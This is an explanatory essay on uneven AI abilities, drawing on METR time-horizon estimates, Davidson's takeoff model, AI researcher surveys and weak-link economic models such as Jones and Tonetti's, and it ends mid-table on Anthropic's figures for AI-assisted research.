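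School ages are a poor scale for a system whose abilities don't resemble any child's. In the ten-ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for general knowledge but zero for on-the-spot reasoning, vision and storing new memories. Aschenbrenner may be right about overall progress, but his chart is no reason to expect that a system at the researcher level would remember last week's experiments.

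According to One Useful Thing, Tomas Pueyo accepts that AI will remain uneven but thinks this will stop mattering, because human ability hardly changes while AI's is growing quickly. Even if running a vending machine remains one of AI's weaker skills, AI could become better at it than any person.

Mollick replies that AI might become superhuman in many areas without ever being able to do everything people do. His main example of a gap that could remain is lasting memory. Many companies are trying to build models that learn permanently from new tasks, but the problem may be harder than they expect.

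Pueyo and Mollick disagree about how AI's weakest skills will develop. Pueyo is right if every skill keeps improving, however slowly, and none levels off below human level. If a skill doesn't improve at all, progress in other skills won't close that gap. The rapid rise in scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 supports Pueyo. In Mollick's favor, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing long-term memories. That is weak evidence, though, because programming by language models also looked hopeless until a few years before it took off.

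Toner focuses less on where AI ends up than on the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. A remote worker might have to build a relationship with one person through text and also manage a video call full of people with conflicting goals, as an experienced executive does. AI could already do the first by 2025, but the second may take much longer.

Ten abilities can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders, and the order matters because each new ability changes who has power and who feels threatened, which influences what developers build next. Toner doubts that a drop-in remote worker will appear before less complete systems have transformed everything else. She concludes that people who want AI to help defend against cyberattacks or pandemics should work on that now, because general progress might not bring it in time.

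### How quickly different skills improve

METR's 2025 comparison suggests that some skills start far behind but improve as quickly as the others, while some start close and fall behind. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for maths and programming but grew about as fast, which would keep the lag steady. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly than AI's maths skills, so that gap was growing. METR had too few fields with short horizons to tell whether weak skills usually catch up or stagnate.

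The comparison is now old, but METR still referred to it for differences between fields in its running record of results in September 2026. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Getting from two minutes to an eight-hour day takes about eight doublings. That would take less than three years if the horizon doubled every four months, but 13 years if it doubled every 20 months, the rate for Tesla's software.

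A rough update puts the best agents' time horizon for computer use at between four and six minutes in early 2026. By then, they completed 66.3% of the tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark of ordinary computer work, so their odds of success were about two to one. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives the median time people need for these tasks as about 112 seconds. METR's method assumes that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so the agents would have even odds on tasks a little more than twice as long, or about four minutes. METR's adjustment for tasks that people fail raises this to nearly six.

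Around that time, Claude Opus 4.5 had a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, 50 to 70 times longer. The gap between software and computer use had apparently stayed about the same. But this estimate treats all OSWorld tasks as equally long, and METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 runs from less than two hours to more than 20.

AI has since improved at software tasks faster than the long-run trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within a month, the researcher's own forecasts for software felt much too conservative, and in May METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Unless AI's weaker skills have also started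 improving faster, its abilities have become less even.

### Could automated research fill every gap?

Toner describes a common argument that unevenness is temporary because once AI can do AI research, it will fix its own remaining weaknesses. AI systems already carry out large parts of this research, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. The date is very uncertain. According to METR, a forecasting model by AI Futures can put the first automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending on one assumption about how growth in time horizons speeds up.

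The argument is strongest for gaps caused by a missing algorithm. Erdil thinks that for most mental tasks, developers already have the computing power and data to match the brain and lack only an equally good learning algorithm. They can search for one largely on computers.

Erdil also roughly estimates the search's chance of success. He assumes it could require anywhere from the amount of computation developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, to 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He spreads the odds evenly over the powers of ten in between. If the total computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

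If automated research made each operation a thousand times as productive, the search would cover another three powers of ten and the chance would double. We spread the odds evenly only because we don't know the true ones, so these percentages deserve little weight. But they show how much difference faster research could make if an algorithm is the only thing missing.

Research on drugs, robots or business strategy also has to wait for results from the real world. Mollick points out that even if AI found ten times as many good drug candidates, companies would still have to recruit patients, give them the drug and monitor them. Adding patients makes a trial more precise, but a trial that monitors each patient for a year still takes at least a year.

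If closing a gap takes *R* years of research and *W* years of waiting, making research *k* times as fast shortens the total from *R* + *W* to *R*/*k* + *W*. The following table uses invented figures for three gaps that would each take four years to close, and shows how long each would take if research were ten times as fast.

| Gap | Research (years) | Waiting (years) | Total at the old pace | Total with faster research |
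|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 3.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Household chores | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Business strategy | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

All three gaps close sooner, but no longer at the same time. AI matches people at visual puzzles about three years before it matches them at business strategy. Automated research could therefore speed up progress on every task and still lengthen some parity lags.

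The waiting time could shrink too. A thousand robots can practise at once, simulations can replace some experiments, and a better learning algorithm might need far fewer examples, as Cotra suggests. But the first simulations of a new kind of work need real-world data, and someone has to check that skills learned in simulation also work outside it.

Automated research also can't close a gap that prevents AI from doing the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment dropped promising ideas too early. People would have to fix or work around such weaknesses first.

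An AI could do research despite weaknesses in other areas. Coey imagines one that could reproduce Einstein's 1905 discoveries from what was known in 1904 but still lose to the best human at selling business software. To get better at sales, though, it would probably need practice with real customers.

### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. His answer depends on what he calls the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train a system that can do all the tasks than one that can do only 20%.

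Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more hardware:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

An algorithm that needs half as many operations for the same result therefore counts as a doubling. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000, but he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. He based these estimates on several weak clues.

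| Clue | Suggested gap |
|---|---|
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 100,000 |
| Brain size and intelligence | About 100 |
| Extra training for tasks that take months | More than 100,000 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Limits of 2023 systems and estimates of what full automation requires | Less than a billion |

GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or 90,000 times as much compute (300 × 300). His estimate from brain size starts with data suggesting that a 10% bigger brain adds about five IQ points. Extending this to a brain ten times as big gives about 120 points, which he thinks would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as big might need 100 times as much training compute. He admits that this is a heroic extrapolation.

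The size of the gap largely determines how long the transition takes. In Davidson's simplest calculation, developers cover one factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. Better software, better hardware and growing budgets add about 0.4 powers of ten a year. A gap of 10ᴳ then takes roughly this many years:

T = (G − 1)/0.4

A hundredfold gap would take 2.5 years to close, a gap of the size Davidson thinks most likely would take 7.5, and a 100-million-fold gap would take 17.5. These estimates leave out any help from AI. A more detailed simulation using his best guesses gave about 12 years without that help and five years with it, because automating some research tasks speeds up work on the rest. When he varied the assumptions, the median was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

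If all cognitive tasks were equally hard for AI, the gap would be 1 and the transition would be immediate. Davidson's estimate therefore partly measures unevenness, but it expresses every difference between tasks in effective compute. His model doesn't include training data or practice environments as separate inputs, and it ignores delays in putting AI to use. Tasks that are hard because feedback is slow don't fit the model well, and they may be among the last to be automated.

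*Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* gives five arguments for longer timelines. Davidson acknowledges that it is hard to measure what share of tasks AI can do, so even an accurate estimate of how long the transition will take would leave people unsure when it starts.

### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the third of four that AI Impacts has run since 2016. For each of 39 tasks, about 250 researchers estimated when AI could do it. They expected AI to have at least an even chance of doing most of the tasks within ten years. They expected a few to take much longer: 17 years for installing the wiring in a new home, 19 for writing a high-quality machine-learning paper, 22 for proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 for solving famous open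 problems in mathematics.

The surveys also ask when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each reaches a 50% chance.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
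| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports it as 122 years away. The latest figures, published in September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. Only 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey responded, and researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The survey answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

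The differences are strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the contradiction. Respondents to the occupations question first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have thought of physical work only when imagining whole occupations, or estimated when companies would adopt AI rather than when they could.

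A later forecast fits the idea that physical work is part of the explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expects it in 2050 if it arrives this century. This date is much closer to the survey's date for all tasks than to its date for all occupations. But the forecast came from a different group more than a year later, and excluding the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 makes the date earlier.

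Forecasts also depend on how the same question is worded. In the 2023 survey, some respondents named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task better than people, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance by particular years, and their combined estimates put the 50% point 34 years away. The forecasts show that researchers expect AI to match people at some tasks long before others, but the exact dates are unreliable.

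### How earlier forecasts turned out

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts with what had happened by 2023. A few of the results show how the errors differed by kind of task:

| Task | Forecast | First achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2021 |
| Answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2022 |
| Writing a history essay for high school | 2023 | 2023 |
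| Folding laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | Not by 2023 |

The researchers were too cautious about code and questions and too optimistic about laundry, which robots still struggled with in late 2026. Moravec's paradox would predict these errors, though four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

Some of the 2023 survey's longest forecasts may also have been too cautious. Researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but Mollick reported an apparent solution after three, though amid controversy. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, an AI-written paper has also passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though this falls short of the high-quality paper the survey asked about.

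Researchers in the 2023 survey most often named occupations in computing or mathematics as among the last to become fully automatable. Those are now among the fields where AI has improved fastest. The prediction could still come true, because fully automating a job is much harder than automating most of its tasks.

Older lists of AI's limits often included limits that applied only to the methods of the time. Erdil quotes an influential 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne argued that computers would do well at tasks for which programmers could write explicit rules. Neural networks then learned many tasks for which nobody knew the rules. In the late 2010s, economists began to describe AI as a machine for making predictions, and soon afterward AI began to write and draw.

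In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo based a list of predictions on how long tasks take people. A "one-hour AGI", for example, beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have one hour. He predicted that by the end of 2025 the best people would still be better than AI at writing novels, sticking to a plan for several days, making scientific breakthroughs, and doing ordinary manual work.

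The list seems to have held up fairly well at its deadline, when METR's longest measured software horizon was about five hours. It looked weaker by late 2026, when models could sometimes complete software tasks that take a person two working days and an AI had apparently solved a major mathematical problem. People were still clearly better at manual work, and there is no agreed way to compare novels.

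Ngo was less accurate about one thing he expected AI to do. He gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any person at any computer task that takes an office worker ten minutes. Early in 2026, the best agents still trailed people on OSWorld, where the median task takes less than two minutes. By the estimate above, AI's time horizon was then about five hours for software but only about five minutes for operating a computer, so no single time limit could have described both.

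## How far do the remaining human tasks hold back the economy?

One slow step can limit a whole process, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a job takes people 100 hours, and machines learn to do 90 hours of that work 100 times faster. That part now takes 54 minutes, but people still need ten hours for the rest. The job takes 10.9 hours, so it runs about 9.2 times faster than before. Even if the machines took no time at all, the job would still take ten hours, so it can never run more than ten times faster than it did originally.

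If machines do a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − a) + a/k)

Once the machines are fast, making them faster adds little. Another tenfold increase in their speed would raise the gain from 9.2 to 9.9. If they instead stayed at their original speed but took over five of the ten hours of work that people still do, the gain would rise to 16.8. Economists call steps like those ten hours of human work weak links.

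### From one job to a whole economy

An economy can adapt in ways that a single job can't. Customers can buy more of what machines make cheaply, and workers can move to the tasks that still need people. How much this helps depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used this idea to study AI in 2019. They treated the economy as a collection of tasks that machines gradually take over, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, who build on their work. If every task is equally important, total output *Y* depends on the output *yᵢ* of each task as follows:

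Y = (average of yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs two wheels for every frame, and *Y* equals the output of the scarcest task. When σ is between zero and one, every task is still essential, but more of the other tasks can partly make up for a shortage of one. When σ is above one, no task is essential.

With σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and the formula becomes

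Y = 1/(average of 1/yᵢ)

Suppose every task starts with the same number of workers and produces one unit, so output *Y* is 1. Machines then take over 90% of the tasks and produce unlimited amounts of each, so 1/*yᵢ* falls to zero for those tasks. If the displaced workers don't move, the remaining tasks still produce one unit each. The average of 1/*yᵢ* across all tasks falls from 1 to 0.1, so output rises tenfold.

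If all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks has ten times as many workers and produces ten units. The average is then 0.1 × 1/10, or 0.01, and output rises a hundredfold.

With no substitution (σ = 0), output stays at 1 if the workers don't move to the remaining tasks, because the scarcest task still produces one unit. Output rises to 10 if they all move. The workers can move in the 100-hour job, since someone who no longer has to do 90% of the steps can spend the whole day on the others. On an assembly line with a different specialist at each of ten stations, speeding up nine stations wouldn't increase output.

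If people still do a share *m* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/*m*)^(σ/(1 − σ)) when workers stay where they are and (1/*m*)^(1/(1 − σ)) when they all move. The table includes σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use.

| Share automated | σ = 0, workers stay | σ = 0, all move | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, all move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, all move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
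| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last tasks matter greatly, because going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by as much as automating the first 90% did. Moving people to the remaining tasks matters just as much. Whatever the elasticity, it multiplies output by another 1/*m*, where *m* is the share of tasks people still do.

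*GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, can be run with workers who move freely between tasks or with workers who never move. Neither assumption is realistic. The model's documentation calls the second extremely conservative, and the first leaves out the time workers need to retrain, since a redundant programmer can't become an electrician in a week. In the example with σ = 0.5, output would rise 55-fold if only half of the displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks, or if they all moved but were half as productive as the people already doing those tasks.

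### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

Jones and Tonetti, whose March 2026 draft is marked preliminary, give two reasons for choosing an elasticity (σ) as low as 0.3. First, a review of many studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour put the average at 0.3, though some recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be higher than σ, because firms that get better machines also give them new tasks. Second, computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. When σ is below one, an input that becomes abundant earns a smaller share of income. Neither argument settles how well AI that performs whole tasks could make up for scarce human work.

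The gain from automating a group of tasks without limit also depends on *s*, the share of the economy's costs they account for:

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1% at σ = 0.3 and by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive work makes up one third of GDP. They report that making it unlimited and free would raise GDP by 18% at σ = 0.3, though their formula gives 19%. The gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5, and output would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

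These calculations leave out what the displaced workers do next. If cognitive workers earn a third of GDP and other workers another third, moving all the cognitive workers to the remaining human tasks would double the labour available for those tasks. Assuming that the newcomers are as productive as the people already there and that capital stays fixed, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. That is still small for unlimited free cognitive work, but much of the shortfall in the 19% estimate comes from assuming that nobody moves.

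As a basis for their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one by different dates. For American private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity would have disappeared, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

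This result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. They defend this assumption with the popular version of Moravec's paradox, that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, but there is little evidence for that version.

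They then simulated two futures. In one, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | Historical pattern | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead in productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
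| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |

In the historical scenario, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at its initial rate. In the computer scenario, growth becomes explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

Jones and Tonetti also tested what happens if machines can never do 3% of tasks, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia at night or running a kindergarten class. Growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Almost all income then goes to workers, because machines' output is so abundant that it earns almost nothing. But in the historical scenario, this future looks the same as full automation for the next 75 years, so over that period the pace of automation matters much more than whether the last few tasks can be automated.

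Charles Jones draws a similar conclusion in a separate essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist (2026) summarizes the essay's forecast in the title *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*.

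Many AI researchers expect much faster growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The forecast is higher because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner.

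In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year adds roughly *x*/(1 − σ) to growth, if capital's share of income stays about the same. At σ = 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with a historical rate of 1.7%. Someone who accepts all of Jones and Tonetti's assumptions about weak links could therefore still expect such rapid growth if they believed that AI would automate tasks about 12 times as fast as past technology did.

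### O-ring models of jobs

Weak links also affect individual jobs. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which production has many steps and a failure at any of them ruins the product. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's argument that, by the same logic, when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

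Suppose a product has ten steps and a person does the last one. If each of the other nine succeeds 90% of the time, all nine succeed only 39% of the time, so the person's care is often wasted on a product that is already ruined. If machines raise the success rate of each of those nine steps to 99%, all nine succeed 91% of the time, and any improvement in the person's work is worth 2.4 times as much.

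*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker spends on it, and the value of the job's output is all the task qualities multiplied together. If a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Imas, who explains the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls this the focus effect.

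Because of this effect, automation can be worthwhile even when the machine does worse work than the person did. Suppose a job has *n* tasks and machines take over *k* of them. Output rises if the machines' quality, as a fraction of the worker's original quality, is greater than

((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

In a job with ten tasks, a machine that takes over one task needs only 39% of the worker's original quality. Machines that take over five need 50%, and those that take over nine need 77%.

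The value of automating one task also depends on which others the firm has already automated. If machines exactly match the worker's original quality, automating six of ten tasks raises output to 39 times its original level. Automating a seventh lowers it to 37 times, because the worker, with only four tasks left, was already doing that one two and a half times as well as the machine would. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may need to automate several tasks together or none, even if machines improve gradually.

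These multiples are unrealistically large because the model puts no limit on the benefit of extra time. A lawyer who spends ten times as long on a contract won't make it ten times as good. The model is more useful for explaining why partial automation can raise a worker's pay when the human tasks limit the result. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that popular measures of "exposure", which add up the tasks AI could affect, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

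Higher productivity can still lead to job losses. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, then become able to make ten each. The firm needs only one worker if customers still want ten calculators a day, but it needs more than ten workers if lower prices increase sales more than tenfold.

The number of tasks in a job matters too. Imas considers long-haul truck drivers more vulnerable than management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. Driving is most of a trucker's job, so a company that automates it can save the whole wage. A consultant also has to talk to clients, coordinate a team and win support for a plan, so automating the data analysis leaves most of the job in place.

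A reader commenting on Imas's article pointed out that in a job with many tasks, each new tool makes the worker more valuable until only one human task is left, which is when employers have the strongest incentive to automate it. Rising wages may therefore be poor evidence that a job is safe.

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* when this would be good for workers. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend more time on strategy, and lower prices might bring in more clients. But there might be too little legal work left for all the lawyers. Wages and employment can move in opposite directions. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining problem-solving may pay better but employ fewer people.

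### When users can't see the weak spots

Firms can work around a weak link only if they know where it is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Users may know how good the AI is on average, but not whether their own task lies near one of those points.

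Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge with spans of two and eight metres between its pylons. The average span is five metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the eight-metre spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If spans over six metres are too dangerous, a benchmark that reports the plain average makes the bridge look safe when it isn't. If the pylons are placed at random, the experienced average is twice the plain average.

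In the full model, λ is the density of known answers, and the AI's expected squared error is 1/(3λ). Each user has a tolerance for error *q*, which is low when mistakes are costly or hard to check. An answer is worth 1 if it is perfect, nothing if its expected squared error equals *q*, and less than nothing if the error is larger. Users who can't tell good answers from bad ones should therefore adopt the AI only if

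3λq ≥ 1

Below this threshold, improvements to the AI don't help these users. A system could improve steadily for years without helping a hospital or law firm, then become worth using after one more small improvement.

Users who can see how reliable each answer is can use the good ones and ignore the rest, so they benefit even below the threshold. At the threshold, where users who can't see this gain nothing, they get about a third of the value of a perfect system by Gans's formula. Other users would need an AI with about 50% more known answers to gain as much. A reliable warning about uncertain answers can therefore be worth as much as a considerably better model.

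Gans also argues that larger models remain uneven. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to one and four metres, but people still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. The average span they experience falls to 3.4 metres, below the six-metre limit, so the unevenness no longer stops them from using the bridge. The proportions stay the same because Gans assumes that larger models gain knowledge at random. In practice, developers often work on known weaknesses. His model is theoretical and includes no measurements of real systems, but it fits the experiment in which consultants relied on GPT-4 for the one task it was likely to get wrong.

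### Evidence from research and software

Cochrane reviews combine the results of many medical studies. One Useful Thing describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 of them in two days, which would traditionally take about 12 years of work. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations, extracted the data and ran the statistics, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished results. These limits caused less than 1% of the errors, but they meant an expert still had to handle the unusual cases.

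The weak link prevents full automation here, but most of the time is still saved. Twelve working years are about 2,900 working days. Suppose the expert's part takes 1% of that, or 29 days, though we can't infer the actual time from the share of errors. The whole job then takes about 31 days, which is more than 90 times faster than before. Almost all of the remaining time is human work, so a faster AI would hardly shorten the job.

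Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. Code review may be one of the bottlenecks, since He and colleagues (July 2026) report that programmers with AI write code faster than others can review it.

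The formula for the 100-hour job can be applied roughly to the release figures. An increase of 180% makes coding 2.8 times as fast. With everything else unchanged, releases would rise by 30% if coding had originally taken about 36% of the time needed to produce one. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the highest figure for activity, and some of the extra code may have been experiments or mistakes. But it shows that a large gain at one step is compatible with a small gain in finished products. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is another limit.

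### Ways around weak links

One reply to these models is that firms can redesign work to avoid the slow step. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models a job as a series of steps in which AI can do several in a row without a person. A firm may then give AI a step that people do better, because bringing in a person would interrupt the chain.

Suppose AI does steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 of a job, and someone has to spend 15 minutes checking its work at the end of each unbroken run. A person can do step 3 in 10 minutes, while AI makes mistakes on it that take a person 20 minutes to fix. If a person does step 3, there are two runs to check, and the job takes 40 minutes of human time. If AI does step 3 as well, there is only one run to check, and the job takes 35 minutes of human time, so the firm saves five minutes by giving AI a step that a person does better.

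Demirer, Horton and Immorlica report that AI is more likely to do a step in practice when it also does the neighbouring ones. This fits their theory, but the reason may instead be that neighbouring steps are similar. In their model, better AI can also bring disappointing returns at first. If workflows change so that AI does neighbouring steps together, a list of tasks at which people still beat AI will overstate how much work stays with people.

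Redesign sometimes requires changing an institution. Publishers could make supplementary files easier for AI to read, which would remove part of the weak link in the Cochrane study. Drug companies have less freedom to redesign their process because the American regulator requires people to review their applications. Such a rule can delay a process even if AI could do every step well.

Another reply is that demand may shift towards what machines make. If personal lessons from a teacher remain expensive and AI tutors become very good and nearly free, many people will choose the tutor. The teacher's work is then no longer essential to learning, even though AI never learned to do it. In the economists' formula, this means a higher σ. Jones and Tonetti's own results for cognitive work vary greatly with σ, from a 19% gain at 0.3 to more than a tripling at 0.75.

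Past spending gives some reason to doubt that demand will shift far enough. As computing power became cheaper, people bought far more of it but spent a smaller share of their income on it. However, Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks that people have always done, so their main model has no entirely new products for customers to switch to. They tried a version with new products and say many of its predictions were the same, but they leave a full treatment to later research.

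The strongest reply is that an economy can grow a great deal before machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks done by people in American private business fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023. With σ = 0.3 and a roughly steady division of income between workers and capital, the formula implies that this shift alone raised output per worker about sixfold, even though the tasks people still did in 2023 were weak links throughout. The gain took 73 years because machines took over tasks slowly.

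## Can AI transform the world or endanger it while still below people at some tasks?

Machines produced that growth without matching people at everything, and they often achieved the same results as people in a different way. Deep Blue probably judged chess positions less well than Garry Kasparov did, but it beat him in 1997 because it could search far more moves. An AI system might likewise speed up scientific research or shut down a power grid while still unable to load a dishwasher. The date when AI matches people at every task may therefore be a poor guide to when it becomes economically important or dangerous.

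### When a system can avoid its weaknesses

After Go programs had beaten the best human players, people found that the programs misjudged large loops of stones, and that intermediate players who knew this could beat them. Most people would have assumed that a champion needs to judge such loops well. The programs won without this skill until their opponents learned to steer games towards such loops.

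It therefore matters who or what decides which skills a system has to use. Suppose a system has three ways of reaching a goal, which work 95%, 90% and 20% of the time. If it can choose, it succeeds 95% of the time. If circumstances determine the method at random, it succeeds 68% of the time. If an opponent chooses, it succeeds 20% of the time. Raising the worst method from 20% to 60% would add nothing to the success rate in the first case, 13 percentage points in the second and 40 in the third.

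Some goals can be reached in only one way. A robot can't put away dishes without gripping them, and weak-link models describe how one unavoidable step like this limits a whole process. So a list of tasks at which people still beat AI doesn't show whether AI could do something important. We also need to know whether the goal requires each task and whether a person could do it instead.

### Evidence from AI research

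An AI system doing AI research has a lot of freedom to avoid its weaknesses. Nobody is trying to make it fail, people can do the parts it does badly, and extra attempts can sometimes make up for poor judgement. Suppose 10% of an experienced researcher's ideas work, but only 2% of an AI's. Ten of the researcher's ideas then have a 65% chance of including at least one that works, and 50 of the AI's have a 64% chance. Trying five times as many ideas is a reasonable substitute for judgement if each experiment takes an afternoon on one machine, but not if each one ties up a large part of a company's chips.

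Morris and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that engineering is a major bottleneck in machine-learning research. If so, a model that programs well could speed up the research even if its research ideas are poor. It could also get more out of the available chips by scheduling experiments better or making code more efficient.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, and the company produced most of it.

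| Measure | Result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, with ratings by Claude |
| Speed-up of research due to AI, August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Anthropic |
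| Staff productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Staff, in informal polls |
| Pace of progress, compared with before October 2025 | About 2 times | METR, using Anthropic's data |

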